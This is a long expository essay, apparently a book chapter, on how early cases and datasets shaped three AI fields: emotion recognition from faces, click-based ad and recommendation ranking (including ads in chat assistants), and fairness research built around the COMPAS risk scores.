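After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) drew on Ekman's work for a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). Officers watched travellers for signs of stress, fear or deception, using what Crawford describes as a set of 94 criteria. Ekman trained about a thousand screeners. He claimed a trained observer could detect deception with 70 per cent accuracy from the face alone, and nearly 100 per cent by also watching gestures and body movements.

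Even a good detector would flag mostly innocent people at an airport, because attackers are so rare. If ten of a million passengers planned an attack, and officers judged 70 per cent of both the guilty and the innocent correctly, they would pick out seven attackers and about 300,000 innocent people. According to *Reading Faces*, a history of attempts to judge people by their faces, the TSA spent $900 million on the programme between 2007 and 2013. In November 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, advised limiting the programme's future funding. It cited reviews of more than 400 studies, which had found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better.

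SPOT probably had little effect on the emotion labels used in software. Its officers looked for signs of feelings that people were trying to hide, including "microexpressions" that last less than a tenth of a second, and still photographs labelled with one word each are little help in detecting those signs.

Advertisers had a more visible effect on the data. In 2009 Rana el Kaliouby and Rosalind Picard founded Affectiva, which grew out of their research at the MIT Media Lab. The company promised brands insight into consumers' "unfiltered and unbiased" responses. According to Crawford, it collected the expressions of more than 10 million people in 87 countries, and workers based mainly in Cairo labelled the videos by hand.

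In 2013 researchers from Affectiva and MIT released part of this material as AM-FED, a set of 242 webcam recordings of people watching Super Bowl commercials. Coders marked smiles and a selection of FACS action units frame by frame, rather than sorting the faces into six emotions. Viewers also reported whether they liked the commercial and wanted to see it again. These labels suit advertisers, who want to know whether a joke worked and at which second people smiled, but seldom need to detect disgust. Researchers also get reports from the people whose faces were recorded, which Ekman's photographs lacked. But a smile, unlike a click, doesn't show that a viewer acted on an advertisement.

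El Kaliouby has said that six emotions are far too few for this kind of technology. So when a sponsor with different needs could pay for new labels, they replaced the old ones fairly easily, much as gene names replaced people and places as the categories labelled in biomedical text.

### Scowls without anger

The most thorough challenge to the assumptions behind the software came from five researchers who did not all share a theory of emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on Ekman's six emotions and found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But it also found that expressions have limited reliability, because angry people often do something other than scowl, and that they lack specificity, because people also scowl when confused or concentrating. It concluded that researchers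 had not done enough to establish how far the results generalise across cultures and situations.

A facial expression can predict an emotion better than chance and still be an unreliable sign of it. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people in an office are angry, and that 30 of them scowl, as do 90 of the other 900. Scowling is three times as common among the angry, but only 30 of the 120 people who scowl are angry, so software that reported anger at every scowl would be wrong three times out of four.

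Other studies had similar findings. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that when actors portrayed emotions in detailed scenarios, only fear, happiness and surprise, out of 13 categories, had even moderately reliable and specific expressions. Gendron and colleagues (2018) reviewed newer research in small-scale societies and found that people interpret faces in diverse ways. For example, people in the Trobriand Islands, also in Papua New Guinea, and on Matemo Island in Mozambique matched smiles to happiness on a little over half of trials, and matched most other expressions to the expected emotion less often.

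Defenders of basic emotions do not claim that every angry person makes the same face. They attribute many exceptions to "display rules", customs about when to hide or exaggerate a feeling. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers specify the rule before they see the face. *Reading Faces* also reports a survey of emotion researchers that Ekman published in 2016. Between 76 and 91 per cent considered each of anger, fear, disgust, sadness and happiness to be empirically established. Fewer than half said the same of surprise, which is still a standard label in software.

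Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, two psychologists who also think that faces carry a good deal of information about emotion, instead attribute much of the trouble to a list that is too short. They have proposed 28 categories of facial expression, including awe, embarrassment and amusement, with gradual transitions between many of them. *Reading Faces* cites later work by Cowen, Keltner and others as some support for the view that people around the world use the same expressions in similar contexts. A longer list would help with the proud father, but it would not solve the problem of specificity, because viewers can agree on what a face shows and still be wrong about what the person feels.

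Some companies have accepted this point. Microsoft told customers that emotions were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". It later warned that expressions alone do not represent people's internal states, and phased out general access to its face analysis service. Amazon's developer guide likewise says that its software assesses only a face's appearance. HireVue, which sells video job interviews, dropped facial analysis in 2021.

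### The labels after the ban

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The reasons given in the law's preamble include limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the three weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues had listed. The ban does not cover recording volunteers while they watch commercials, so Affectiva's original business remains legal.

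Meanwhile, language models have made it possible to do without a fixed list. A multimodal model, which handles images and sound as well as text, can describe the father as proud but sad to say goodbye. The 2025 round of MER, a series of public contests in emotion recognition, included a track in which systems could use any emotion words. It also kept a track with six fixed labels: happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, worry and neutral. That list has worry and neutral in place of fear and disgust, which were among Ekman's six.

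The case that military funding shaped the categories used in emotion recognition is weak. ARPA's money made the early experiments possible, but the categories came from Tomkins, and the contract ended about four decades before FER-2013. Crawford gives the military a larger role, noting that the Defense Department began collecting facial photographs soon after the 1992 workshop. That programme appears to have been FERET, which was meant to identify people, not to read their feelings.

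Ekman's theory explains the choice of words better than the funding does, since few people would have independently come up with a list that includes disgust but omits pride. But the theory alone can't explain why one label per face became so common, because Ekman had also helped to develop two richer methods. The likeliest reason is that single labels take less work, and Crawford makes a similar point when she writes that "the theory fit what the tools could do." A person can assign a word in seconds and a computer can score it automatically, while FACS needs trained coders and a set of ratings needs many more judgements.

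The design of Ekman's experiments may have had a deeper influence than his six emotion words. *From seeing to showing*, a recent review, suggests that the early dominance of his theory encouraged researchers to study how people perceive expressions more than how they produce them. Software trained on strangers' labels has the same bias, however many emotions it lists. To test whether it can recognise what somebody feels, researchers would need evidence from that person.

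## Recommendation and ranking: the advertising click as the measure of success

Websites can record everything their users click. These records suit research on recommendation and ranking, the parts of AI that choose what to show each user and in what order. They cost almost nothing to collect and, unlike the labels in emotion datasets, come from the users themselves. Early recommenders did not use them. GroupLens, a system from 1994, asked readers of online discussion groups to rate articles from one to five. Two decades later, most large services ranked items by users' behavior, and much of the research on predicting that behavior came from companies that sold advertisements.

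### Why an auction needs probabilities

When somebody searches for running shoes, many advertisers compete for a few places on the page. Each names the most it will pay for a click, and usually pays nothing if the user ignores the advertisement. The bids alone therefore don't tell the search company what it will earn, so it ranks the advertisements by

expected value of a view = bid × predicted probability of a click

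| Advertisement | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Expected value of a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 1% | 2 cents |
| B | $0.50 | 5% | 2.5 cents |

B wins, although it bid only a quarter as much as A. In a second-price auction the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. For B this is 40 cents, because 5 per cent of 40 cents equals A's 2 cents. A social media company that sells clicks on sponsored posts has to make the same calculation.

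The predicted click rates must be accurate, not just in the right order. Suppose a predictor adds one percentage point to both rates, giving 2 and 6 per cent. It still ranks B as more likely to be clicked, but A now appears to be worth 4 cents a view and B only 3, so A wins. A pays $1.50 a click but gets only one click in 100 views, so the company earns 1.5 cents a view instead of the 2 cents B would have brought. Users also see an advertisement that fewer of them want. A predictor is calibrated if users click about 5 per cent of the advertisements to which it gives a 5 per cent chance, and likewise for every other probability.

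McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, describe how Google trained such a predictor for its search advertisements. After each view, the system compares its prediction with what the user did and suffers a logarithmic loss:

loss = −y log(p) − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability of a click, and y is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. If five of 100 users click, a program that always predicts "no click" is right 95 times, so counting correct guesses is a poor measure of how well a program predicts clicks. Average logarithmic loss is lowest when the program predicts the true rate. It is about 0.20 for a program that predicts 5 per cent every time, compared with 0.24 for 1 per cent and 0.22 for 10 per cent. The same penalty pushed emotion classifiers towards false certainty. A click log avoids that problem because it records every view separately.

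Google corrected errors that remained after training by comparing predicted with observed click rates on different slices of its traffic. But the predictions also influence the data, since nobody can click an advertisement that the system didn't show. McMahan and colleagues write that, because of this loop, they could not give theoretical guarantees about the correction's effect without strong extra assumptions.

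### What the money paid for

In *Model Ensemble for Click Prediction in Bing Search Ads*, Ling, Deng and colleagues valued even a 0.1 per cent improvement in the accuracy of click prediction at hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies that sold the advertisements also employed the researchers, so the field's first funder and first use are hard to tell apart.

Google's system made many billions of predictions a day. It described each view of an advertisement by features such as the words in the ad and the query. A typical view had only hundreds of the billions of possible features, and in some models half of the features occurred just once in the training set. The system used logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each feature present and turns the total into a probability of a click.

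Much of the research went into reducing the memory and computation this required. Google's engineers stored each weight in 16 bits instead of 64, which saved 75 per cent of the memory with no measurable loss. They kept every query that led to a click but only a fraction of the others, which they weighted to keep the predictions unbiased. If they kept one unclicked query in ten, each counted ten times in training. They also gave each weight its own learning rate, so that the weight for a new brand could change quickly while the weight for a common word like "shoes" hardly moved after millions of examples. This change cut one measure of error by 11.2 per cent, in a setting where 1 per cent was a large gain. Other researchers were developing similar methods at about the same time, and learning rates that adapt to each weight are now standard in training neural networks, including those unrelated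 to advertising.

Dropout, which removes randomly chosen inputs during training, had improved image recognition but usually made Google's click predictions worse, probably because the data were already sparse. At Facebook, which had 750 million daily users and a million advertisers, Xinran He and colleagues passed the features through decision trees before applying logistic regression. According to *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), the combination beat either method alone by more than 3 per cent.

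Outsiders could not see these companies' logs, so a public dataset had a large effect. In 2014 the French advertising company Criteo released a week of its data, about 45 million ad views, for a contest scored by logarithmic loss. Each record contained 13 numbers, 26 categories and whether the user clicked, but Criteo hid what the numbers and categories meant. It later released a log of more than four billion views. Researchers have used both datasets to compare recommender designs in general, and MLPerf, an industry test of how fast computers train AI models, adopted the larger one.

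A researcher can improve a score on Criteo's data without knowing what the advertisement sold or who saw it. The data doesn't show whether people were glad they had clicked, so anyone who wants to study that needs a new dataset. This limit on what researchers can study with the data is the clearest way advertising could have had a lasting effect on the field, though researchers chose Criteo's data partly because few companies had released anything as large.

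### Learning by trying

A system trained on past clicks has little data on an article published a minute ago. To collect some, it has to show the article to readers who might have preferred something else. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must divide the coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. In a contextual bandit, the system also has information about each user, such as age or past reading.

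*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applied this idea to the news panel on Yahoo's front page, with a click as the reward. Its algorithm chose the article with the highest total of predicted click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty. On a dataset of over 33 million events, it got 12.5 per cent more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored differences between users, and its advantage grew when data were scarcer.

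Trying every new algorithm on live readers would have been slow and risky, so the team tested theirs on old records. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) explains that Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to some of its visitors. The new algorithm picks an article for each of these visits in turn. If its pick matches the article the visitor saw, the researchers keep the visit and record whether the visitor clicked; otherwise they discard it. With 20 articles in the pool, about one visit in 20 is usable. The random choice matters because articles picked by an earlier algorithm would have reached a biased selection of readers.

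In 2011 Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li, both then at Yahoo, used advertising and news data to revive a much older method, Thompson sampling. Suppose article A has had 60 clicks in 1,000 views, and article B has had 2 in 50. A looks better, but B's true click rate is still very uncertain. Thompson sampling draws one plausible click rate at random for each article and shows the article with the higher draw. Under a neutral starting assumption, it would show B about 40 per cent of the time, and less often if further views confirmed that B was worse. Chapelle and Li found that the method did as well as or better than the popular alternatives, and worked well even when click data arrived late.

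Companies also wanted to estimate what would have happened if they had chosen differently, which researchers call counterfactual estimation. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) developed methods for this using the advertisements in Microsoft's Bing search engine. In an invented example, a system randomly shows advertisement A to 80 per cent of visitors and B to the other 20 per cent. Among 1,000 visitors, A gets 16 clicks and B gets 10. To estimate the result of an even split, the analyst multiplies A's clicks by 50/80 and B's by 50/20, which gives 10 + 25 = 35 clicks, compared with the actual 26. The method fails if the system never showed B, and gives erratic answers if it showed B only a few times.

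These methods also work with rewards other than clicks. William Thompson proposed his method in 1933 with medical treatments in mind. HeartSteps, a research app that encourages exercise, has used it to decide when to send a suggestion, with steps walked as the reward. Advertising revived interest in the mathematics and paid for large tests of it, but later users could replace the click with an outcome they cared about more.

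Yahoo's news test had a further safeguard because human editors maintained the pool of articles and refreshed it every hour. The algorithm used clicks only to choose among stories that the editors already considered good. Social networks later applied similar predictions to posts that no editor had read. Academics kept using Yahoo's records. *TS-UCB* (2020) tested a new bandit method on front-page visits from ten days in October 2011, probably because few companies publish data from showing items at random.

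### From stars to viewing records

Netflix, then mainly a company that rented DVDs by post, offered researchers a different measure. Between 2006 and 2009 it ran a contest on more than 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that about 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. The format was that of DARPA's contests, and the score was the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

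Netflix promised $1 million to the first team to reduce the error of Netflix's own system, 0.9525, by 10 per cent. A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won with an error of 0.8567. A rival team submitted an equally good entry 20 minutes after the winner.

Netflix never used the winning system. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, wrote in 2012 that the company had adopted two methods from the contest's first year, but that the later gains did not seem to justify the engineering work. Its business had also shifted towards streaming. DVD customers chose films days in advance and could rate them afterwards. Streaming customers wanted something to watch immediately, and Netflix could see what they started, finished or abandoned. The contest's score was a poor guide to what to show them, because it counted an error about a film the customer would never watch as much as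 an error about the first film on the list.

Customers' ratings also differed from what they watched. In 2017, when Netflix replaced its star ratings with thumbs up or down, its product executive Todd Yellin said that customers gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, yet watched the silly films more. Viewing is a better predictor of what a tired person will play tonight. But the star ratings could still have been right, since people may sincerely want to watch more documentaries than they do.

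Netflix also moved to using observed behaviour, although it relied on subscriptions and carried no advertisements until 2022. Two members of the team that won the Netflix Prize, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky, had already helped to publish a method in 2008 that recommended television programmes from viewing records, since viewers seldom rate what they watch. The main difficulty was that somebody who hasn't watched a programme may dislike it or may never have heard of it. Netflix and the television researchers made much the same choice as the search engines, mainly because records of behaviour were so plentiful. Advertising supplied many of the tools, but it was probably not the only reason for the change.

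### What Twitter's ranking amplified

The link between advertising and social media feeds is clearest in how they calculate a post's rank. Code that Twitter published in the spring of 2023 predicted the probability that a user would take each of several actions, multiplied each probability by a fixed weight, and added up the results. This is the auction's formula with weights in place of bids. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, so a reply was worth 27 likes. For example:

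| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score from these two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photograph | 10% | 0.1% | 0.064 |
| An insult to the other party | 2% | 1% | 0.145 |

The insult scores more than twice as high, and the formula weighted angry and friendly replies equally. It subtracted points if a user was likely to report a post or ask for fewer like it, but few people do either.

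Smitha Milli and colleagues tested the effects on real users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), which the journal PNAS Nexus published in 2025. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and the first ten that the person would have seen if Twitter had shown the latest posts from accounts they followed. The participants answered questions about all of these posts in random order. Because everyone judged both sets, differences between people could not explain the result.

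Among political posts, 62 per cent of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46 per cent of the algorithm's political posts and 38 per cent of the chronological ones. Participants said that the posts chosen by the algorithm made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but for political posts they preferred the chronological feed.

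The study compares two complete feeds, so it cannot isolate the effect of ranking by predicted actions. Twitter's algorithm also added posts from accounts that people didn't follow, for instance. The chronological feed contained anger too. But the result for political posts is hard to explain if likes and replies reliably show what people want to see. Users objected to only some of what the algorithm did, so a company that looked only at average satisfaction could have missed their complaint.

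Milli and colleagues also ranked the collected posts by whether each participant wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and hostility, but the political posts that remained tended to come from the participant's own side. A feed that follows people's stated wishes might therefore be calmer but more one-sided. Such a feed would also need many survey answers, which most users won't give, so a company would probably have to predict them from behaviour.

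There is a reasonable case for continuing to use clicks. A click takes a little of the user's time, and people don't click to impress a researcher. People with unusual tastes leave records without answering a survey. In search advertising, as McMahan and colleagues point out, the company earns money only when somebody clicks, which gives it a reason to show advertisements that people want. This argument is weaker for headlines and video titles, because a click shows only what looked attractive beforehand. YouTube's engineers reported in 2016 that ranking by clicks promoted deceptive videos that people soon stopped watching, so they ranked by expected viewing time instead. This dealt with misleading titles but still measured behaviour, and people can spend a long time on something they later regret.

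Companies have begun to give users more direct control over recommendations. In December 2025 Instagram started letting Americans see and edit the list of topics it uses to choose their short videos. The system still learns from what people watch, but it now also uses the preferences they state.

### Advertisements in chat assistants

Chat assistants learn to answer partly from people's judgements of which reply is better. In 2026 OpenAI also began charging for advertisements in ChatGPT by the click. It had announced in January that it would test advertisements there, two days after Google said it had no current plans for them in its Gemini app, as Goldman (2026) reports in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called advertising a "last resort", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. In *Our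 approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

When the test began in February, advertisers paid for views. In May, OpenAI introduced payment by the click because, it said, a click can show that an advertisement was relevant and helped somebody move towards a decision (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). The company's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click and describes a second-price auction weighted by relevance. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year and most campaigns bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases.

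Advertisers probably played a large part in this quick change. The Next Web notes that paying by the click matches how they already judge results on Google and Meta. OpenAI adopted what its customers already knew, as typewriter makers did with QWERTY. Criteo, whose data had trained a generation of click predictors, was one of the companies through which advertisers could buy the ads.

So far, clicks affect which advertisements ChatGPT users see, but not the answers they get. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes separate models and code for the two. A language model reads the conversation and proposes advertisements, other checks assess their relevance and likely engagement, and an auction sets the placement and price. This separation keeps advertisers' bids from affecting the reply. Advertising income could still influence which features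 OpenAI builds, or which kinds of conversation it tries to encourage.

Clicks have already proved an incomplete measure in this setting. In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that the advertisements drew clicks at a reasonable rate but that problems arose after the click. OpenAI gives advertisers tools to track purchases and sign-ups, which are better measures than clicks of whether the advertisers made money but don't measure whether the buyer was pleased. In September the company began testing sponsored agents, which let people talk to a business's own chatbot after clicking its advertisement.

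Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in conversation, already carried advertisements in the United States. In October, Google extended them to ten more countries and, for American users, to follow-up questions, according to *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026). Anthropic still rules out advertisements in its assistant, Claude, though Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the company's stock market flotation and heavy spending commitments could make that policy harder to keep.

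## Fairness research and its first case, criminal risk scores

Fairness research asks whether automated decisions about loans, jobs or bail treat groups of people differently, and what to change if they do. In its best-known case, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by the American news organisation ProPublica, found that a score used in courts made different mistakes about Black and white defendants. Neither the courts nor the score's maker had asked for the analysis, but researchers soon adopted its data as a standard test. This first use spread without a sponsor, unlike in advertising, where the first funder and the first use were hard to tell apart.

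*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers had tested fairness methods on German bank loans and American incomes by 2009, so criminal risk scores were not strictly the field's first case. The older datasets help show which of the field's habits could have come from the courts.

### The score and the audit

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a product of Northpointe, now called Equivant. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive in jail, and the software gives them scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk that they will offend again. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

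Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases at random and found errors in just under 4 per cent. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, because Northpointe's guide said the score predicted this. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count.

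For the main comparison, the reporters used two years of data on 7,214 people and combined the medium and high scores into one "higher risk" category.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate (higher scores among those not rearrested) | 45% | 23% |
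| False negative rate (low scores among those rearrested) | 28% | 48% |
| Precision (rearrests among those with higher scores) | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who were not rearrested were thus nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher score. Among defendants who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. The reporters took this way of comparing errors from a Salvation Army researcher's 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release programme. The study had found a similar gap in a different risk score.

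Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. The company relied on the comparison in the table's last row, which shows that about 60 per cent of defendants with higher scores were rearrested, whether they were Black or white. A higher score therefore meant much the same thing for both groups. Three criminologists, Anthony Flores, Chris Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel, also tested the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Institute (CJI). In its reply to the company, ProPublica agreed about the 60 per cent but pointed out that the mistakes in the other 40 per cent fell differently on the two groups.

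### Why both sides could be right

The two sides used different measures of fairness, and both sides' figures were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the measures conflict whenever one group is rearrested more often than the other.

Suppose that a share p of a group's N members will be rearrested. This share is the group's base rate. If the software misses a share FNR of these people, it correctly labels p × (1 − FNR) × N people as higher risk. With a precision of PPV, it also makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the (1 − p) × N people who will not be rearrested gives

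false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In a hypothetical example, software predicts who will be rearrested in two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, its precision is 60 per cent, meaning that 60 per cent of the people it flags are later rearrested, and it misses 35 per cent of future rearrests.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will be rearrested | 500 | 400 |
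| Correctly labelled higher risk | 325 | 260 |
| Wrongly labelled higher risk | 217 | 173 |
| People who will not be rearrested | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

In Broward County the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. A score with equal precision for both groups therefore had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

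However, the formula shows only that different base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, not that the imbalance had to be this large or take this form. COMPAS missed 48 per cent of white reoffenders and 28 per cent of Black reoffenders. If it had missed only 28 per cent of white reoffenders and its precision had stayed the same, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32 per cent instead of 23.

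Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no cutoff between low and higher risk. They asked for three things. The score should be calibrated, like a good click prediction, within each group separately. The people who will not be rearrested should have the same average score in both groups, which we can call x. The people who will be rearrested should also have the same average score in both groups, y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

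(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

and therefore x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1 and the division is impossible. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to one of these two cases.

Mathematics alone cannot determine which measure a court should prefer, because the choice depends partly on what happens to people with higher scores. Suppose each of them spends 30 extra days in jail. Among people who would not have been rearrested, Black defendants would serve about six days more on average than white defendants, because their false positive rate was 21 percentage points higher. If a higher score instead brought help with finding work, a false positive might do no harm. Chouldechova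 makes this distinction and calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### One decision, two groups, one moment

Much of the later research follows the 2016 dispute in considering a single yes-or-no decision, dividing people into two groups, measuring them once and comparing error rates. Each of these choices simplified the situation in Broward County.

The score had ten levels, and a judge made the decision. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a critique whose contributors include criminal justice researchers, stresses how much happens after the software produces a score. Kentucky releases some low-risk defendants automatically, but most places leave the final decision to judges, who often ignore the recommendation. Some studies suggest they do so more often when the defendant is Black. A score with equal error rates could therefore still lead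 to unequal detention.

The data contained six racial categories, but Chouldechova used only the two largest, which covered 85 per cent of the people. Kleinberg and colleagues also described two groups, for simplicity, although their definitions work for more. Software now reinforces this choice. All the methods in AIF360, a popular toolkit from IBM, support two outcomes and two groups, and *Where to Intervene?* (2026) gives this as one reason for turning all its datasets into yes-or-no tasks. Researchers can still use more groups, as *FairSplit* (2026) does by dividing the COMPAS defendants into four by gender and age.

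A single comparison also leaves out what happens over time. An arrest raises a person's later scores, a higher score makes detention more likely, and even a short detention can do lasting harm. Bao and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to follow people for longer to study how such disadvantages build up.

The court case cannot have introduced all of these habits. The income and loan datasets already had yes-or-no answers, as do many tasks in machine learning. Error rates also did not replace every other measure. Researchers still often use demographic parity, which was common before 2016 and requires a system to select the same share of each group. ProPublica's analysis added a famous example in which unequal errors did obvious harm to people.

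### Three datasets and their faults

The field came to rely on a few datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles from 2014 to June 2021 and found 226 datasets, over 100 of which appeared only once. The most popular was Adult, a set of American census records, with 118 uses. COMPAS had 81 and German Credit 35. No court or police force had designed any of them to test fairness software.

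The Adult dataset comes from a 1994 survey and is used to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Ding and colleagues found that this threshold was above the incomes of 76 per cent of Americans, but of 88 per cent of Black Americans and 89 per cent of women. A program that always guessed "below" would therefore be right more often for Black people and women than for the population as a whole. A standard model was right 85 per cent of the time overall, but 91 per cent for Black people and 93 per cent for women, although models are usually less accurate for these groups. When Ding and colleagues lowered the threshold to around $25,000, making the predictions fairer reduced accuracy much more than it did at $50,000.

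The German Credit dataset covers loans from 1973 to 1975, and its original documentation contained serious errors. Many studies used the dataset to compare men and women, but Fabris and colleagues explain that it cannot support this comparison because single men share a code with women who are married, separated or divorced. The documentation also reversed another code, so fewer than 5 per cent of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany seemed to be German. A corrected version appeared in 2019, but some researchers continued to use the data to compare men and women.

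In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Barenstein found a different kind of fault in the COMPAS data. The reporters had dropped people with less than two years of records if they had not been rearrested, but had kept them if they had. This mistake inflates the base rates of rearrest and the precision of the scores. It doesn't affect the false positive rates, which count only people who were not rearrested.

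A deeper problem is that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Suppose that half of each group commits a new offence, but police arrest 80 per cent of the offenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other. The records will show base rates of 40 and 30 per cent, even though both groups offended at the same rate. The formula still holds for the records, but policing may account for some of the difference in base rates that makes the conflict unavoidable. Software can also have equal error rates when predicting arrests but unequal error rates when predicting crimes. Bao and colleagues doubt that researchers can correct for this, because nobody has a reliable record of who offended.

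They also describe experiments that treated a prediction of "high risk" as the outcome a defendant would want, because the dataset labels it "positive". That would make sense in hiring, where a positive prediction means a job. Such errors are easy to make when researchers use a dataset about jail as a generic test of software.

### Whether researchers moved on

Use of the old datasets seems to have fallen after these criticisms, but not enough to displace them. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compared 280 uses of datasets in publications up to 2021 with 64 uses at two conferences in 2023.

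| Dataset | Share of uses up to 2021 | Share of uses in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30.0% | 20.3% |
| COMPAS | 24.6% | 12.5% |
| German Credit | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Folktables | not yet available | 15.6% |

COMPAS's share fell by about half, but the 2023 figure is based on eight uses, and the earlier count covered more conferences. Ding and colleagues built Folktables from newer census surveys to replace Adult. It includes tasks about employment, health insurance, moving house and commuting. They kept the $50,000 threshold for the income task so that it could substitute for Adult, but they also offered other thresholds.

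Later counts cover particular branches of the field and show no clear trend. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), which covers systems that learn from data held in many places, found Adult in 33 of 48 works and COMPAS in 12. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 studies that used Adult, 37 that used German Credit and 30 that used COMPAS. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026) still named these three as the usual tests, though its experiments replaced Adult with Folktables and kept COMPAS.

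Some researchers accept the criticism but still use the data. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) agrees that COMPAS has no reliable record of the truth, but uses it because the earlier method the paper improves on had been tested on it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) runs experiments on all three datasets, acknowledges that, "however standard", they have problems, and adds newer census tasks. This is lock-in much as Arthur described it. Bao and colleagues add that authors who leave out a familiar dataset risk rejection, and may have less than a week to respond when reviewers ask for another experiment. COMPAS is also free, ready to download and includes demographic labels.

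Some researchers seem unaware of the criticism. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) says that its five datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, need no further cleaning for fairness research.

The narrow choice of data matters because results on one dataset, such as Adult or COMPAS, are a poor guide to results on others. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled 44 datasets and tested seven well-known fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected group. No method was consistently best, and many of the changes in accuracy or fairness were tiny.

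### The same formulas fifty years earlier

The continued use of the COMPAS data is fairly good evidence that the first case shaped the field. The measures of fairness are weaker evidence, because researchers had developed most of them decades earlier. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces them to American research on school and employment tests after the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

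In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for one group. She compared admission test scores with later college grades at three institutions and found little bias of this kind. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depended on how a college used a test, and proposed that the ratio of applicants selected to applicants able to succeed should be the same for every group. That year Richard Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's standards conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the groups do equally well on average. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later.

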